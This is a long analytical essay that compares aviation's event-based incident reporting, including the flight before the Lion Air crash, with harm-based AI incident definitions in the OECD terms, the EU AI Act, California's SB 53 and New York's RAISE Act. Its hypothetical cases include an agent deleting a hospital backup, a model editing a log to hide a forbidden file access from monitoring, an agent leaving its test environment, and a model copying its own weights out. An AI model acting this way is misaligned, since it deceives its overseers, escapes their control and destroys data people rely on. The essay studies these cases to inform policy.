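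European law goes further than ICAO's standards in protecting reports. Annex 19 obliges states to protect voluntary reports but only recommends the same protection for mandatory ones, and the 2026 revision keeps this difference, perhaps because people who have to report need less encouragement. That reasoning would make sense for crashes and other events that are hard to hide. It is much less convincing for a list full of events known only to a cockpit crew, because mandatory reporting then depends on the crew's goodwill almost as much as voluntary reporting does. ICAO seems to accept this in a note to the recommendation, where it calls a reporting environment without punishment for reasonable actions "fundamental to safety reporting".

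Even when a report is protected, Annex 19 lets authorities use the information to correct a safety problem, for instance by ordering airlines to inspect a type of sensor. Some of these measures will be unwelcome to the person who reported. A pilot who has to go back to the simulator after describing a mistake may feel punished by the training.

Whether staff report events also depends on feedback. ICAO observes that staff submit very few reports when they think the company collects them only to satisfy a regulator, and it recommends involving staff in analysing the reports and deciding what to do next. Even with strong legal protection, a captain who reports five false door warnings and hears nothing back may not report the sixth.

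### What the totals can show

An authority that received 500 reports of bird strikes last year can't tell from this figure whether there were 550 strikes or 2,500. A rise to 700 reports wouldn't necessarily mean that flying had become more dangerous. ICAO warns that a large number of reports may reflect a sincere effort to find hazards early. Colorado's hospital reports presumably grew much more because of changes in reporting than because of changes in medical care.

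When managers set targets for the number of reports, the totals become even harder to interpret. ICAO says a maximum may discourage people from reporting, and a minimum may lead staff to report trivial matters to reach it. ICAO suggests watching the trend instead.

To estimate what share of events people report, a researcher needs a second record that does not depend on the same people. Aviation has several. Flight recorders store stall warnings and unusual manoeuvres, radar data can show when two aircraft came close, and airport staff find dead birds on runways. The researcher can check each event in the second record against the reports and count how many have no report.

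Even then, the result can mislead. A dead bird beside the runway may have hit an aircraft whose crew felt nothing, and European law doesn't require anyone to report an event they don't know about. Counting that bird as a failure to report would make pilots seem less honest than they are. The second record also omits birds that fall outside the airport, so it can miss strikes that crews knew about and didn't report. Similarly, radar can show that two aircraft were close, but not what the crew saw on their displays.

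The capture rate for one kind of event is also a poor guide to the rates for others. An emergency call has witnesses on the ground and a recording, so a captain who failed to report it would be taking a risk. A two-second stall warning has neither. Emergency calls are therefore probably reported fairly completely, but brief stall warnings may well not be. A single capture rate for a whole list would average over these differences, and the missing reports might be concentrated in the entries that depend most on the crew's honesty.

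### The flight before the Lion Air accident

On the evening of 28 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air flew from Denpasar, on Bali, to Jakarta and landed safely. The next morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta with a different crew and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The investigation by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, lets us compare what happened on the earlier flight with what its crew recorded.

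European reporting law did not apply, because an Indonesian airline was flying between two Indonesian cities, but the European list is still a useful reference for the kinds of event involved. Engineers had just replaced a sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the wing, and the replacement was misaligned. FlightGlobal reports that the stick shaker, a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, activated as the aircraft lifted off. The aircraft then repeatedly pushed its own nose down by adjusting the tail. The Jakarta Post's *Lion Air JT610 was unfit to fly, says KNKT* (2018) reports that investigators found the stick shaker's activation in the flight recorder data.

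The crew also had unreliable speed and altitude readings and made an urgency call to air traffic control, according to KNKT's preliminary *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018). The flight therefore had at least three kinds of event on the European list: a stall warning, misleading instruments and an urgency call. The captain of a European airliner would have had to report all of them.

On arrival, the captain told the engineers about the problem and wrote in the aircraft's log that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light for the control system had come on. He also sent the airline an electronic report, which mentioned that the automatic trim had moved in the wrong direction. But he left the stick shaker out of both, and he did not write in the log that the crew had used the runaway stabilizer checklist to stop the aircraft from pushing its nose down.

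The engineers checked the aircraft and it returned to service. KNKT later listed the gaps in the log among the factors that contributed to the accident, in a passage that the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. Because of those gaps, neither the engineers in Jakarta nor the next crew knew about the continuous stick shaker or the checklist, so both found it harder to respond correctly.

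The second crew faced much the same fault. KNKT's final report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), describes how the automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six and a half minutes, while the pilots kept trimming it back up. For part of that time the first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which took more than a minute to find. The previous crew had found a checklist that worked. Knowing this might have saved the aircraft, although KNKT identified other causes, including the system's design and how the crew handled a very difficult situation.

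The case shows that people can leave out a listed event even when they have no obvious intention to hide anything. The captain described the symptoms he presumably thought would help the engineers. He may have seen the stall warning as a mere by-product of bad instruments, since the aircraft was not about to stall. When a list of reportable events includes stall warnings, pilots are supposed to report them whatever they think caused them.

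Whether the false stall warning had to be reported would have depended on the exact wording of the entry. Under the Middle Eastern example list, a crew need not report a stall warning if they conclusively establish that it was false and their response to it caused no difficulty. A crew that had traced the trouble to the captain's instruments could have used this exception in good faith. The European entry has no such exception, so the warning would have been reportable. A false warning can be the first sign of a dangerous fault, and this one came from the same sensor that was making the aircraft push its nose down.

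But a report to the authority would almost certainly have arrived too late. The accident happened the morning after the Denpasar flight, when a European captain would still have had more than two days to report to the airline, and the airline a further three to pass the report on. A later article in The Jakarta Post (2018) reports that KNKT found at least six malfunctions on the aircraft's flights since 26 October, and even that whole sequence would have fitted within the first 72-hour deadline. The next crew needed a complete entry in the log. Occurrence reports serve a slower purpose, helping an authority notice the same fault in other aircraft.

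Lion Air disputed part of this account. Its president director, Edward Sirait, said that engineers had checked the aircraft's airworthiness before it left Denpasar. An investigator said that the stick shaker problem made the aircraft unairworthy and that the crew should not have continued to Jakarta. The flight would probably count as a serious incident under ICAO's two questions, but the safe landing may have made this harder to recognize that evening.

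One flight can't show how often crews omit such events. Investigators examined this one closely only because of what happened the next day. Many other flights with an unreported stall warning will have ended without an accident or an investigation, and nobody compared their logs with their flight recorder data.

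## AI definitions based on harm

The false stall warning on the flight from Denpasar would have been reportable in Europe even though the aircraft landed safely. Most definitions of an AI incident rely on a general test of harm, so an equally harmless AI failure would not count as an incident. These definitions can differ in the kind of harm they cover, how severe it must be, how the AI system must have contributed, and whether the harm must have happened.

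Suppose hospital software ranks emergency patients by urgency and gives a low rank to a man who is having a heart attack. The potential harm is injury to health, which practically every definition covers. Its severity can vary, since he may wait an extra hour and recover fully, or he may die. The software contributes indirectly, because a nurse acts on its ranking, and a definition could exclude such indirect harm. If the nurse instead notices his grey face and moves him to the front, the software has made the same mistake but he comes to no harm, and many AI definitions do not cover such cases.

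### Incidents, hazards and near harm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposed a widely used set of terms in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). It calls actual harm from AI an "AI incident" and potential harm an "AI hazard", so the case of the man whom the nurse moved forward was a hazard. It calls the worst incidents "serious AI incidents". The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, has one category for both actual and potential harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it records any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated".

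| Definition | Kind of harm | Severity | AI's contribution | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident (OECD) | Health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities, environment | Any | Development, use or malfunction led to it, directly or indirectly | Yes |
| Serious AI incident (OECD) | The same | Death or serious harm; for infrastructure, also irreversible | The same | Yes |
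| AI hazard (OECD) | The same | Any | Development or use could lead to it | No |
| Incident (AI Incident Database) | People, property, environment | Any | A system is "implicated" | No, and an allegation is enough |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | Serious, except for rights; for infrastructure, also irreversible | An incident or malfunction led to it, directly or indirectly | Yes |

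The database's wording would be hard to accept in a statute. An editor can record a newspaper report that a family blames a chatbot for a death without deciding whether the family is right. An unnecessary entry takes the editor a little time, but an unnecessary duty to report costs a company money and may lead to an investigation. The OECD wanted terms that countries could share rather than a statute, and it left each country to decide which incidents and hazards to cover.

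### The four harms in the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a serious incident is any "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that results, "directly or indirectly", in death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The wording is close to the OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident", except that the EU's item on rights lacks the word "serious".

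The Act doesn't define "incident" or specify how much harm is serious. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad criticism from industry, which found such terms confusing when it tried to set up reporting procedures. The European Commission tried to clarify them in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. High-risk systems are those whose uses the Act singles out as dangerous, such as sorting job applications or steering a surgical robot.

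The draft defines serious harm to health fairly broadly, including a hospital stay, the temporary loss of a bodily function, and psychological illness that keeps someone from significant parts of normal life. Damage to property must generally make it unusable for its purpose. The repair cost isn't decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

For fundamental rights, the European Commission adds a threshold that is not in the Act. It would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, because authorities might otherwise receive many reports that need no action. On this reading, if a company's software rejected one applicant because of her ethnicity, the company would have broken the law, but the software's provider would not have to report it. The threshold is a sensible way to avoid covering too many incidents, although a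 court might object that lawmakers used the word "serious" in the other three items but not in this one.

The infrastructure item is narrow even without the guidance. If a faulty AI system cut off a city's electricity overnight and engineers restored it by morning, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible, so this item would not cover it, however many people lost power. If someone died because a ventilator failed, the first item would apply instead. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the EU definition leaves out many harms that common sense would call serious, and the blackout seems a fair example.

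The electricity company would probably still have to report it under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. NIS2 covers incidents that have caused or are "capable of causing" severe operational disruption, and requires an early warning within 24 hours. EU lawmakers have therefore been willing to include potential harm in other reporting laws. Where such a law already applies to a high-risk system, the AI Act often requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. AI built into aircraft is outside Article 73 altogether, since the Act leaves aviation to its own rules.

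### "Directly or indirectly"

The European Commission explains this phrase with a but-for test. An incident caused the harm if, without the incident, the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in the form it did. For example, a radiologist might miss a tumour because software marked the scan as clear. The software's mistake indirectly caused the harm if the radiologist would probably have found the tumour without it. If the radiologist never opened the software's result, there would be no causal link. Even with a causal link, the software's maker would not have to report this harm under Article 73, which limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights.

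A but-for test alone would cover a very wide range of incidents, so the draft limits it to systems used for their intended purpose or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. It excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use" or from unexpected user errors. European aviation law takes nearly the opposite approach, since its catch-all entry for human performance treats a crew's mistake as a reason to report. The AI limit is also open to dispute. Trusting a system too readily is a user error, and a provider that would rather not report an incident could call that error unexpected, even though overreliance on software is very common.

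The draft's examples of an "incident or malfunctioning" are misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. These resemble entries in an aviation annex, but under the Act each is reportable only if one of the four harms follows. The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. That description is hard to apply when a criminal clones a voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings, because the software may have worked exactly as its makers planned. The OECD's definition fits this case more easily because it covers harm from the "use" of AI as well as from malfunctions.

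### How long the provider has

Article 73 ties the deadline to the kind of harm. A provider must report immediately, and at the latest:

- 2 days after becoming aware of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or of a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several countries
- 10 days after becoming aware of an incident in which someone died
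- 15 days after becoming aware of any other serious incident

The maker of an AI safety system for lifts has 15 days to report a failure that puts a passenger in intensive care and 10 days to report one that kills a passenger, even if the software did the same thing in both cases. A provider that lacks some of the facts may send an incomplete report first. AI providers presumably get longer than the 72 hours given to European pilots because they have more to find out, including who was harmed and whether the system was a likely cause.

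After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A software update can erase the faulty version, whereas an airline that replaces a door sensor still has the old sensor to examine.

### The draft and the moving dates

The European Commission announced the draft in *AI Act* (2025) and asked for comments by 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. When the Commission later proposed amendments to the AI Act, it still listed this guidance as under preparation. There is no clear sign of a final text since then, so the interpretations above may still change.

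The amendments became law in July 2026 as the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys. It did not postpone Article 73, which still formally applies from 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, therefore lists the reporting duty for AI in regulated products as applicable since that date.

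In practice, the duty probably has little effect yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see how a company could be the provider of a high-risk system. Under the transitional rules, if a company puts a recruitment tool on the market before December 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to it only if the company significantly changes the design after that date. The company can keep selling new copies of the old design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have to comply by August 2030. Some of the tools that employers use today may therefore never come under Article 73.

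The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. Normally they go to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. But if a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same applies to systems within very large online platforms and search engines. This should make it easier to pool reports, because one office will see those about the same developer from across the EU.

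### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use that a regulator could classify as high-risk. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Omnibus did not postpone this duty.

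Article 55 uses the term "serious incident" for models, but the definition in Article 3(49) covers only AI systems. A model is the trained component inside a system such as a chatbot. The European Commission acknowledges this mismatch in its draft on Article 73 and refers model providers to two other documents. One is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter includes a commitment on serious incident reporting (Commitment 9), and companies can follow the code to show that they comply with Article 55. The code also calls for signatories to monitor their models after release, which helps them learn of incidents they need to report.

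The other document is the Commission's guidelines on how it applies the term "serious incident" to general-purpose models. The guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the four harms. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, nobody might be harmed for months, if ever, so under the four harms alone the provider could argue that it had nothing to report. The addition moves the European definition somewhat closer to a list of events, although somebody still has to decide which breaches are serious. It may also matter for the AI agent break-outs of 2026. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider at least one of these break-outs reportable but warn that later ones may not be.

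The Commission has published a template for reports under Article 55. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that filing a report does not count as admitting wrongdoing. This is reassuring, but it protects people who report much less than European aviation law does.

Only the AI Act and the regulations that amend it bind companies. The guidelines and the draft guidance show how the Commission understands the Act, but courts can disagree. A model provider that ignored the guidelines would still be taking a risk, because the AI Office enforces Article 55. According to the Omnibus, codes of practice have "limited legal effect", and a company that follows one does not automatically count as compliant. The OECD's terms and the AI Incident Database's definition are not binding. The addition of cybersecurity breaches comes from a document that is not legally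 binding.

### A chatbot and a suicide

A 19-year-old student talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night for four months. At first it urges him to see a doctor. After thousands of messages, it has begun to agree with him that nothing will help, and he takes his own life.

When a family alleges that a chatbot contributed to a man's death, the kind of harm and its severity are clear, but the chatbot's contribution is hard to establish. He might have been ill for years, lost a job that spring and stopped answering his friends' calls. It may be impossible to establish whether he would have died without the conversations. The AI Incident Database can record the case on the family's allegation alone, but the OECD's definition requires someone to conclude that the chatbot led to the death, at least indirectly.

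A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply, though Article 55 would if the underlying model has systemic risk. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 55 covers the providers of such models and not the companies that deploy them. If the student had used a companion app from a small firm that rented access to another company's model, the firm would have had no duty under Article 55, and the model's provider might never have learned his identity.

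Even a developer that runs its own chatbot may not know that a user has died. It has the conversation, but it can see only that the user stopped writing, as thousands do every day. The user's parents know about the death but may not be able to unlock his phone to read the conversation. The developer may first hear of the case from a lawyer, perhaps a year later, and the reporting period starts only when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

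An event list could include chatbots encouraging self-harm. The conversation itself would then be reportable, even if nobody knew what happened to the user afterwards. An obvious objection is that this could produce too many reports. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among users in the United States. For 2024 they found two entries, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

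A drafter would have to decide whether all those conversations count as one incident or thousands. A harm test would greatly reduce the number, but nothing would be reportable until someone died or fell seriously ill. The list entry could also miss this case, because the chatbot's answers changed gradually and no single message may have been bad enough to qualify.

### A hiring tool that discriminates for a year

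A software company sells a tool that sorts job applications. The tool has learned to mark down applicants from certain districts, so it rejects most people from one ethnic minority. Employers see only the applicants who pass, and the others receive a rejection email. This goes on for a year before a journalist sends out matched applications and publishes the results.

The CV-sorting tool is high-risk AI, as the European Commission's general page on the *AI Act* gives such software as an example. The Commission's draft guidance also lists similar systems, which exclude candidates by ethnicity or gender, as an example of a reportable breach. If the tool went on the market after the high-risk rules took effect, the provider has 15 days to report the problem after learning of it. If employers in three or more countries used the tool at the same time, this may also be a widespread infringement,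 which must be reported within two days. The shorter deadline would make little difference, because the tool had already been rejecting candidates for a year.

An event list would probably miss this case, because nothing crashed, no alarm sounded and no single rejection looked strange. A drafter who had never thought of postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity would not have written an entry for them. The harm test covers the case regardless of the mechanism, which is a major advantage over a list. A list could include an entry for audits that reveal a large gap in selection rates between groups, but it would catch only cases that somebody had audited.

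Yet the harm test did not lead to a report during that year either. To notice the pattern, the provider would have needed to know the ethnicity of people who had applied to its customers, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus allows providers and employers to use it under strict conditions to look for bias, but does not oblige employers to do so. A company that doesn't look is less likely to find something it must report, and the deadline gives it no reason to start looking, because the time runs only once the company is aware of the incident.

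### A deleted backup

A hospital asks an AI agent to free up space on its servers. The agent misunderstands and deletes the backup of all patient records. The live records survive, and staff notice the deletion within an hour. They restore the backup from a copy in another building by evening, and all appointments go ahead.

Under the OECD's terms, this event is at most a hazard, unless the hour of extra work counts as harm. The AI Incident Database could include it as near harm. It is not a serious incident under the AI Act, whether or not the agent is a high-risk system. The European Commission's draft guidance gives the loss of patient data as an example of an irreversible disruption, but only where nobody can reliably restore the data. The hospital had kept a second copy, which the agent did not know about. Without that copy, the same misunderstanding could have been a serious incident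 with a two-day reporting deadline if the agent had also wiped the live records.

In an intermediate case, the live records are gone and technicians don't yet know whether they can recover them. The draft suggests sending an initial report within two days if it is still unclear whether the disruption is irreversible. A harm test can therefore lead to a report of harm that later turns out to be temporary, but only in a real emergency.

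If an event list had included agents that delete data without permission, the deletion would have been reportable at once, and the hospital's IT staff would have known within the hour that the entry applied. The report would have been very useful if 200 other hospitals used the same agent, some of them without a second copy. The hospital might still have to report the deletion under NIS2 if it could have caused severe disruption, but the company that built the agent would not have to.

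### Harm that the provider cannot see

A captain who rejects a take-off knows everything that the European list requires. An AI provider may know what its system did, at least if it keeps logs, but the harm happens elsewhere, often to people who have never heard of the company. For high-risk systems, the AI Act therefore relies partly on the organisations that use them, which must inform the provider "immediately" (within 24 hours, as the European Commission interprets it) when they identify a serious incident. This would work well if a lift injured a passenger, since the company running the building would soon know, but it would not have helped in the recruitment case, because the employers had not noticed anything either.

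Automated monitoring leaves many incidents for people to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. These incidents occurred on the providers' own services, where evidence should be easiest to collect. Sidhu and colleagues add that when harm is spread thinly over many people, both the provider and the organisation using the system may be unable to detect it. Detection then depends on someone complaining, but an applicant who receives only a short rejection email has little reason to suspect the software.

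## US state laws that list events but require harm

The EU AI Act lists harms without specifying the events that might cause them. California's law on advanced AI also lists events, but most of them become reportable only once someone has suffered harm. The governor approved the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

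These companies must report every "critical safety incident". The definition has four entries, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, sets out:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changing or copying of them, that "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized
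- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

Only the deception entry can apply when nobody has come to harm.

### Stolen weights and loss of control

Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights and the developer soon notices. The thieves can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but the developer does not yet have to report the theft to the state. If the thieves use the copy months later to disable a hospital's computers and a patient is injured, the theft becomes reportable, provided the developer learns of the injury and connects it to its model. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models would cover a serious breach of this kind from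 the start.

The loss-of-control entry can apply to an injury as minor as a broken wrist, but it does not cover property damage of any size. If an agent escapes its developer's control and destroys $200 million worth of customers' data but injures no one, the entry does not apply.

The phrase "loss of control" is also open to argument. In the case of the student who killed himself after four months of conversations with a chatbot, his family's lawyer could argue that a chatbot is out of control when it encourages despair against its developer's rules. The developer would probably reply that the chatbot was running normally on the company's own servers and that staff could have switched it off at any time. If the developer is right, SB 53 does not require a report of his death. It also does not require reports about the discriminatory hiring tool or the deleted backup, since neither physically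 injured anyone.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
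- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This is a general harm test that covers only certain causes. If a model gave doctors wrong advice about doses and 60 patients died over a year, the deaths would fall outside the definition, because the model would have done none of these things and the deaths would not be a single incident. A $2 billion cyberattack in which a criminal gang directed a model step by step would probably fall outside it too, because humans were overseeing the model.

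The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

To defend these limits, the committee cites a group of experts whom the governor convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The group advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI models add to that posed by search engines and other earlier technologies. If a poisoner could have found the same recipe on a website, the model added little risk. Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for deciding which risks a company must manage, but it works less well for reporting, because an authority may want to hear about a poisoning before anyone knows what the model contributed.

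It is also unclear how much harm must occur. Suppose a man makes a nerve agent with a model's expert help and releases it in a crowded station, but good ventilation limits the harm to 12 serious injuries. On a strict reading, the risk of more than 50 casualties never materialized, so no report is required. On a looser reading, the risk materialized in part when 12 people were injured, so a report is required. The strict reading seems more natural, although a cautious developer would report the attack anyway. No other entry on the list would cover the attack, because the model did what its user asked, nobody stole its weights and it did not deceive its developer.

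### Deception that harms nobody

Engineers at an AI developer use the company's own model to write software. One night the model opens a file it was told to leave alone, then edits a log so that the monitoring system shows nothing unusual. An engineer notices the discrepancy in the morning.

If a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring outside a test, the company must still decide whether the episode shows a materially greater risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Engineers might disagree about whether the model was learning to evade control or taking a clumsy shortcut to finish a task. By contrast, aviation's "endangered" wording requires only possible danger to one person.

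The deception must be "against the frontier developer", so the entry does not apply if the same model works for a bank and hides its actions only from the bank's staff. The entry also does not cover open disobedience, such as an agent that leaves its test environment through an unsecured connection and keeps an accurate record of doing so. SB 53 did not cover the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, at all.

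Safety researchers often try to provoke deception, and without the exception for tests, a company might have to report its own successful experiments. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so it does not apply when a model deceives its developer during an ordinary test of programming skill.

### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law's text on CounselStack, the report includes the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, whether the developer was using the model internally, and why the incident qualifies. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public may report incidents too, but the office can choose whether to review their reports. Reports are exempt from the state's public records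 law, and from January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary without company names.

The deadline shortens to 24 hours if the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and the developer must then tell the police or another suitable authority. The committee's September analysis gives the example of a company that detects that its model helped to develop a bioweapon. If police find the weapon in a freezer before anyone has released it, it has harmed nobody, and it is hard to see which of the four entries would apply. The 24-hour rule dates from July 2025, when the definition covered more events that cause no harm, so later amendments to the definition also narrowed the 24-hour duty, perhaps unintentionally.

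SB 53 has no equivalent of aviation's voluntary reporting of unlisted events. It encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models, but the incidents must still meet the same definition. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. These summaries might include information about some harmless problems, such as the edited log.

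### How the wording narrowed in two months

The reporting trigger was much broader in the summer of 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version of the bill that made any theft of model weights reportable, whether or not anyone was injured. Loss of control was reportable if it damaged property. Deception was reportable whenever it occurred outside a test designed to elicit it, even without evidence that it increased the risk of catastrophe.

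At that hearing the bill's author, Senator Wiener, agreed to add a fifth entry, which would have required a developer to report the first time one of its models reached a danger threshold that the developer had set. It would have worked much like aviation's entry on stall warnings. The committee argued that such thresholds were already common in the industry and that outside experts could check the results. It quoted an April 2025 OpenAI document that described the company's models as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

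After the July amendments, three of the five entries could apply without harm. By September only one of the four could, and it had a new condition about catastrophic risk. The entry on thresholds was gone, although large developers still had to publish how they define their thresholds and, when releasing a model, a summary of their risk assessments.

In July, however, the committee's amendments broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering its casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, and the threshold did not change again.

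The committee's September analysis lists several changes made "to address opposition concerns", one of which limited some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm". It gives no safety reason for this narrowing. It also repeats a sentence from July about identifying and mitigating potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", a purpose that fit the earlier wording much better. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

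In a letter opposing the legislation, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, feared that companies would face investigations over what a model might make possible instead of "what it has demonstrably done". The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, also writing in opposition, called the definitions vague and asked lawmakers to "eliminate vague triggers". These groups also objected that a developer cannot report incidents in systems that other companies have built on its model and now control.

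These are fair criticisms of some of the July wording, such as the entry on deception, but they do not explain the injury condition for stolen weights. That condition narrowed the entry but also made it harder to apply. A developer can usually establish whether someone copied its weights, since the evidence is on its own servers. Establishing whether the copy later contributed to an injury is much harder, and the evidence may be in another country.

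### The case for a narrow trigger

Supporters of SB 53 praised its precision. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, wrote with allied groups that the bill established a "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents", and Wiener called the incidents "carefully defined". The groups argued that the bill put a low burden on a few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and required little more than those companies already did voluntarily. They also cited the expert group's finding that mandatory reports from developers, combined with voluntary ones from users, would produce the most evidence.

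Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the September version. In its letter, the company argued that the bill relied on disclosure instead of technical mandates and would make existing good practice a legal standard. It wrote that without such a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

The sponsors' letter dates from July, when stolen weights and deception were reportable without harm. It therefore supports naming a few specific events, whether or not the law also requires harm. Anthropic's letter mentions incident reporting only briefly and does not discuss the injury condition.

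A better argument for the condition is that the July entry, which lacked it, covered too much. An employee who opened a folder of weights without permission and closed it a minute later would have had "unauthorized access". A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report, so companies might have reported many such cases to be safe. The bill's supporters may also reasonably have preferred a narrow duty to none, since the governor had vetoed a more ambitious bill the year before, and business groups and OpenAI opposed this one.

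Still, SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts it at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and adds that it is unclear what consequences incident reports will have.

### The list New York passed first

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a quite different trigger in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The text is available in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. Large developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident", which meant any known case of "critical harm" or one of four kinds of event:

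- a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a frontier model

An event on this list was reportable only if it happened in a way that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that, if done by a human, would be a crime requiring at least recklessness or gross negligence.

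The four kinds of event would have been unworkably broad without the evidence test. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake nobody mentioned is behaving "other than at the request of a user", and a student who borrows a friend's password is making unauthorized use of a model. The test would have excluded both. But it would also have required developers to judge whether an event was evidence of a danger on the scale of 100 casualties, and a company reluctant to report could have denied that any single event was.

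Even so, the test did not require anyone to get hurt. Suppose a model copies its own weights to an outside server and staff delete the copy within minutes. The developer would probably have had to report this, because it is an escape of weights and fairly good evidence that the model can get past its controls. Under California's final wording, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also used deception and thereby shown a materially greater catastrophic risk.

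An earlier version of the bill on the New York State Senate website listed the four kinds of event but had no separate entry for critical harm. Under its literal wording, a mass poisoning would have been reportable only if it also fitted one of the four. The legislature then added a general harm test to the list, so that a disaster would be reportable even if nobody had foreseen how it would happen.

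### New York adopts California's wording

IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In New York, a governor can sign a bill as passed while the legislature makes the agreed changes in a second bill. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says the negotiators designed the changes to the RAISE Act to match many of California's provisions. Legislators introduced the second bill on 6 January 2026, and it became law in March.

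The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article. Its new definition of a critical safety incident has the same four entries as SB 53, in the same words. The amendment also defines 15 other terms, but not "loss of control".

The table compares how the different wordings would treat five events. The July column includes the amendments that Wiener accepted at the hearing.

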